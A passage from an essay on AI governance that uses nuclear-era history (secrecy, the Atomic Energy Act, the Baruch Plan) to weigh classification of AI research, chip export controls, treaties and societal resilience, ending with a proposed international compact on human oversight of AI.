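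Secrecy can also reveal information. Soviet scientists realised in 1940 that the Americans must be working on a bomb, because well-known physicists had stopped publishing. In August 1945 the United States released the Smyth Report, an official account of the project, then removed one sentence about a technical problem from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the editions line by line and saw that the problem was important. AI companies run the same risk when their researchers suddenly stop publishing on a subject.

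Secrecy sometimes works, though. In 1940 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in the United States, persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement that showed which material would suit a reactor. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts that German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to a material they could never obtain enough of. Publication might have corrected their mistake, much as news of Ulam's calculations might have spared the Soviet Union years of work on the Tube.

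Zaidi and Dafoe are more concerned about what secrecy does to the government that imposes it. General Groves used his control of information to win arguments and convinced Truman that the American monopoly would last a long time. Vannevar Bush and others expected a Soviet bomb much sooner, but secrecy rules kept them from making their case. The military could not plan properly either. In January 1946 a planning committee asked for 196 atomic bombs to attack Soviet cities, but at the end of that year the country had about seven.

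Defenders of secrecy could reply that Groves was the problem, and that a government could let more people with different views see the information. Zaidi and Dafoe recommend something similar. They also concede that secrecy can help diplomacy by letting leaders make offers that a hawkish public would punish. But giving more people access makes leaks more likely. AI companies face the same dilemma when they decide how much to show outside evaluators such as METR.

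### Classifying AI research

Some people want the government to take over keeping AI methods secret. Mark and Scher examine a scheme modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, in which federal agencies could classify certain kinds of AI research even if it was done outside government. Publishing it would bring the same penalties as publishing other classified information. The scheme is meant to keep dangerous methods from malicious groups as well as rival states.

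Mark and Scher expect trouble in court, because an order that stops people from publishing research is a classic prior restraint, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Judge Warren described the threat from Morland's article in nearly the same words in 1979, and no such harm has become visible since. A judge who knew that history might want better evidence than a prediction. Mark and Scher also think that Congress would have to pass a new law and that agencies might write their rules too slowly to keep up with the research.

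Weights may be easier to control legally than methods. The main precedent is a 1990s case about Snuffle, an encryption program whose author, Daniel Bernstein, needed a government licence to share it abroad. A federal court agreed with him that this requirement restricted his speech. No court has settled how far the principle goes, but Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but probably not its weights. Weights would also be easier to control in practice, since a rival can rediscover an algorithm by thinking about it but has to steal weights or pay to train its own.

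The history of encryption controls is also a warning. The United States treated strong encryption as a military technology for decades, but academics rediscovered methods that government mathematicians had kept secret. By 2000, ordinary computers could run strong encryption and the government had dropped most of the export restrictions.

The Atomic Energy Act may already cover some AI models. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, argue that a model that explains how to build a nuclear weapon may be disclosing restricted data, even if it worked everything out from public sources. A filter might be enough to keep the developer of a closed model within the law. If the model is open-weight, the weights might count as secret, and nobody could recall them after release. But Zhang and Henderson doubt that restricting information is still the right approach when ordinary people may soon have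 models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets. They suggest that governments pay more attention to what people do with the information, as they already do by controlling fissile material.

A new classification law, like the Atomic Energy Act, would not bind researchers abroad, so it would protect only methods that Chinese laboratories had not yet found and published.

### Controlling inputs, and the Baruch Plan

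Other proposals concentrate on chips, and Hatz describes two prominent ones. "Chips for Peace" (O'Keefe, 2024) takes its name from President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Under the proposal, a group of countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and together restrict the supply of chips to countries that stayed out. "Superintelligence Strategy" (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) combines efforts to keep chips and weights from rogue actors with a form of deterrence. Each great power would know that if it tried to dominate the others with AI, they could sabotage its project.

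Both depend on governments knowing what others are doing. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who support controls on compute, accept that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that a release of weights could undermine such controls. Baker (2023), also in the review, is more hopeful and thinks governments could make checking AI agreements no harder than the checks they have managed for nuclear weapons, if they focus on hardware and start developing the methods early. But deterrence by sabotage needs more than a count of chips, because each side must also judge how close the other is to a breakthrough.

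Controls also become harder to maintain as training requires less compute. The American rule on remote access applies to data centres with roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips or more. If the compute needed for an ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 760 chips to train today will take about 250 next year and 28 in three years. To go on controlling that ability, regulators would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips until they were watching ordinary businesses. Supporters can reply that the most dangerous new abilities will appear first on the largest clusters, which is a good reason to control those, but such controls would only delay the spread of these abilities.

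A treaty would also need rivals to agree, and the main precedent is discouraging. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report's plan for an international agency relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment. Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946, and Baruch added penalties that no great power could veto. The Soviet Union responded within days with its own plan, which would have banned the weapons first.

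A June 2026 forum post, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, sums up the Soviet objection that Moscow would have had to accept intrusive inspections in return for a "pinky promise" that the United States would eventually give up its bombs. Talks dragged on until the first Soviet test in 1949, but Zaidi and Dafoe think the real chance of a deal had passed by the end of 1946.

Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They expect rivals to reject any AI agreement that does the same. In their view, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop the weapons from spreading further. They doubt that the United States and China are close to a similar understanding about AI.

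Zaidi and Dafoe's account gives some reason for caution about this lesson. They judge that several causes were each enough to make the Baruch Plan fail, including mistrust that had been growing since early 1945. Baruch preferred no agreement to a generous one, because he expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. A fairer offer might therefore have failed too. But it is hard to see why China would accept terms that the Soviet Union refused when it was much further behind the United States than China is now.

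In recent diplomacy, as in 1946, each side prefers arrangements that suit its own position. NIPP (2026), an American security policy institute, reports that Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. By NIPP's account, the United States is now publicly committed to winning a race. In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, answered with an action plan for global AI governance and a proposal for a world organisation on AI cooperation.

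Export controls avoid this problem because they need the consent of allies such as the Netherlands and Japan but not of China. Boudreaux and colleagues' objection therefore applies much more to treaties than to chip controls. Still, if China sees the controls as an attempt to keep it behind permanently, it has less reason to cooperate on safety.

### Preparing for AI to spread

If controls only delay, governments have to decide how to use the time. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to improve quickly but think its effects will come more slowly, at the pace at which people and organisations adapt to it. They also want governments to reform institutions.

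Resilience does not depend on a secret or a monopoly, and it works against threats from any country, including one's own. But defence does not always keep up with attack. A software company can sometimes fix a security flaw in days, while a country may need years to build the laboratories and stockpiles it would want in a pandemic. If open-weight models follow the frontier by less than a year, countries would have to start building these long before anyone had shown that the danger was real. Even chip controls that some buyers evade could therefore be worth having, because they give countries a few more months to prepare.

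The British government is trying to get agreement on principles first. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. As described so far, the Compact would not lock in anyone's lead or deny anyone chips, so China would have less reason to object to it than the Soviet Union had to the Baruch Plan.

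The Compact would be harder to enforce than the self-policing test ban that Vannevar Bush proposed in 1952. A company can train a model without outsiders noticing, so the Compact would depend on how much companies and governments let the independent checkers see.
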